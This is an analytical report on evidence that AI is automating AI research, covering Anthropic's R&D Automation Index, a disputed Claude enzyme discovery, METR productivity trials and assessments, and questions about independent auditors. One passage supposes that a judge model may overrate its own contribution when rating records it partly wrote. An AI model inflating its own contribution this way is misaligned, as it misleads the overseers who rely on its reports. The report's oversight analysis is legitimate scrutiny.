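Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach to the question, so they may have undervalued a different one. Some graders are co-authors of the study, and its core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Giving the graders several unlabelled papers, some by agents and some by human researchers new to the question, would have tested for this bias. But bias is an unlikely explanation for the rejections, because the graders named specific faults and the reviewing agent had raised many of the same ones.

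Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw most of the same failures. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

Ordinary peer review avoids the problem of graders being attached to their own method, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

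### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work

Anthropic's evidence on automated research comes from its own records. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.

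The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines AL3 as the level at which AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and AL4 as the level at which it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

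Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. A model that favours its own output in comparisons might also overrate its own contribution here, and Claude may have written some of the records it was rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

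The line between AL3 and AL4 matters a lot because most of the work is close to it. If exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and the rater's only mistake is to rate one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, then the true share would be about 19% when the reported share is 26%.

Constant leniency can't explain much of the rise since February, because an equally lenient rater would have reported more than 1% in February too, unless less than a tenth of the work was at AL3 then. Drift in the ratings could explain more of it, if Anthropic rated the later work with a newer model or if staff began to describe similar work differently.

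An outsider can check the arithmetic but not the ratings, because the Slack messages and other records are private. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic says other companies could reproduce the index with third-party validation. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. These evaluators could draw a random sample of tasks, ask the people involved what Claude did, and compare their answers with its ratings.

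Some measures don't need a judge model. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital, calculated from the company's accounts. This would show money moving from salaries to computers, but not who led a project.

Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure whether the research was good. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents completed nearly the whole task from a general instruction, which sounds much like AL4, but the experts rejected both papers. The two results don't conflict, because much of a company's daily work is probably better suited to agents than an open research question is.

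### An enzyme system that another group says it knew

A week after publishing the index, Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed short repeated stretches of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Human scientists did the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other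 scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

Within days, a University of Copenhagen scientist named Mestre disputed that Claude had made the discovery independently. He said in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his group had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched the group's work. This suggests the answer could have leaked from the group's conversations into the model. Anthropic has denied it.

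Other laboratories can test whether the enzyme system exists and what it does, but their experiments can't show where Claude got the idea. A literature search can't either, if the earlier work was unpublished. Anthropic holds the records that could show this, which are the agents' logs from the 21-hour search and its account of which conversations went into training. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof had the same problem with OpenAI's records.

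A match alone is weak evidence of leakage, because different groups can find the same thing in the same public DNA databases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system. But even if nothing leaked, Mestre's account would mean the system was new only to the published record.

### Feeling faster and being faster

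Companies also rely on what their staff say about working with AI, and people are poor judges of their own speed. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial published by METR in July 2025, which used AI tools that are now long out of date. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether they could use AI. Otherwise, they might have used it mainly on easy tasks, making AI look more helpful than it was.

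The table converts the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| What the programmers forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| What they believed after it | 80 minutes |
| What METR measured | 119 minutes |

After weeks of working more slowly with AI than they would have without it, the participants still thought it had saved them 20% of their time. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

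METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers new data from a larger trial that began in August 2025. Programmers who had been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR does not trust these estimates, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the programmer submits only the second five, the trial will find no benefit. Random assignment is still sound for the tasks submitted, but it can't correct for the ones left out. METR therefore thought that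 the true speed-up was probably larger than it had measured, and began changing the experiment.

Without such a trial, companies have only estimates from staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in a risk report, that its models posed little risk from automating research. METR found the argument inadequately supported and considered the staff survey behind it weak evidence. Staff later reported that a newer model, Mythos, had made them four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research estimated the real acceleration at about 1.55 times, with low confidence, and guessed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would also say something closer to 1.5 than 4.

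By October the figure from staff was about 12, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes partly from informal Slack polls. METR called such answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

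The second reason matters even if everyone answers accurately. If the work that takes up half of a project's time becomes 12 times faster and the rest, such as waiting for a model to train, takes as long as before, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of its original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's estimate for Anthropic is much lower than 12. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and described that number as very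 uncertain too.

Estimates of the acceleration in AI R&D depended on access to unreleased models and internal data. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. In figures published with its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

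METR still relied on Anthropic's data. The figure of 1.9 comes from an index of test scores that Anthropic calculates itself. METR warned that such tests favour tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also thought that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

Readers can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern. Readers at least know that evidence is missing, because METR had secured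 the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Anthropic has mixed interests in the result. It was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors. But its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had already crossed it. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

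### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays

Anthropic invited METR to do this assessment and paid no fee, because METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work. METR's *Featured Research* does say that companies have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). METR therefore has no income to lose by displeasing a company, but it could lose its access, which is hard to replace because only Anthropic can supply its own internal data.

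In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators permanently. It plans to embed people from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the R&D Automation Index. Amodei suggested METR as a suitable organisation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment and supported giving evaluators employee-like access.

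Those promises are unusually generous about access. In the passage setting out its plan, Anthropic doesn't say who would select the organisations, who would pay them, or whether they could publish a finding that the company wanted to redact. Since Anthropic will "embed" them, it presumably chooses them. Using several organisations helps a little, because a company would have to find several lenient ones. If the evaluators could see everything but publish only what the company approved, the public would still be in the position it was in after METR's report.

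Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Altman as saying that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety. The word "external" doesn't specify who picks or pays the auditor, or which records the auditor may open. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that hired an undemanding auditor or withheld its logs would face no penalty under it.

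Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, but their independence will depend on the same details as under a voluntary scheme. Companies usually choose and pay the firms that audit their financial accounts, but those firms work to accounting standards they didn't write and can face lawsuits or lose their licences for approving false figures. Auditors of AI research have no settled standard yet for what counts as Claude leading a task, so two honest firms could read the same Slack messages and report different percentages.
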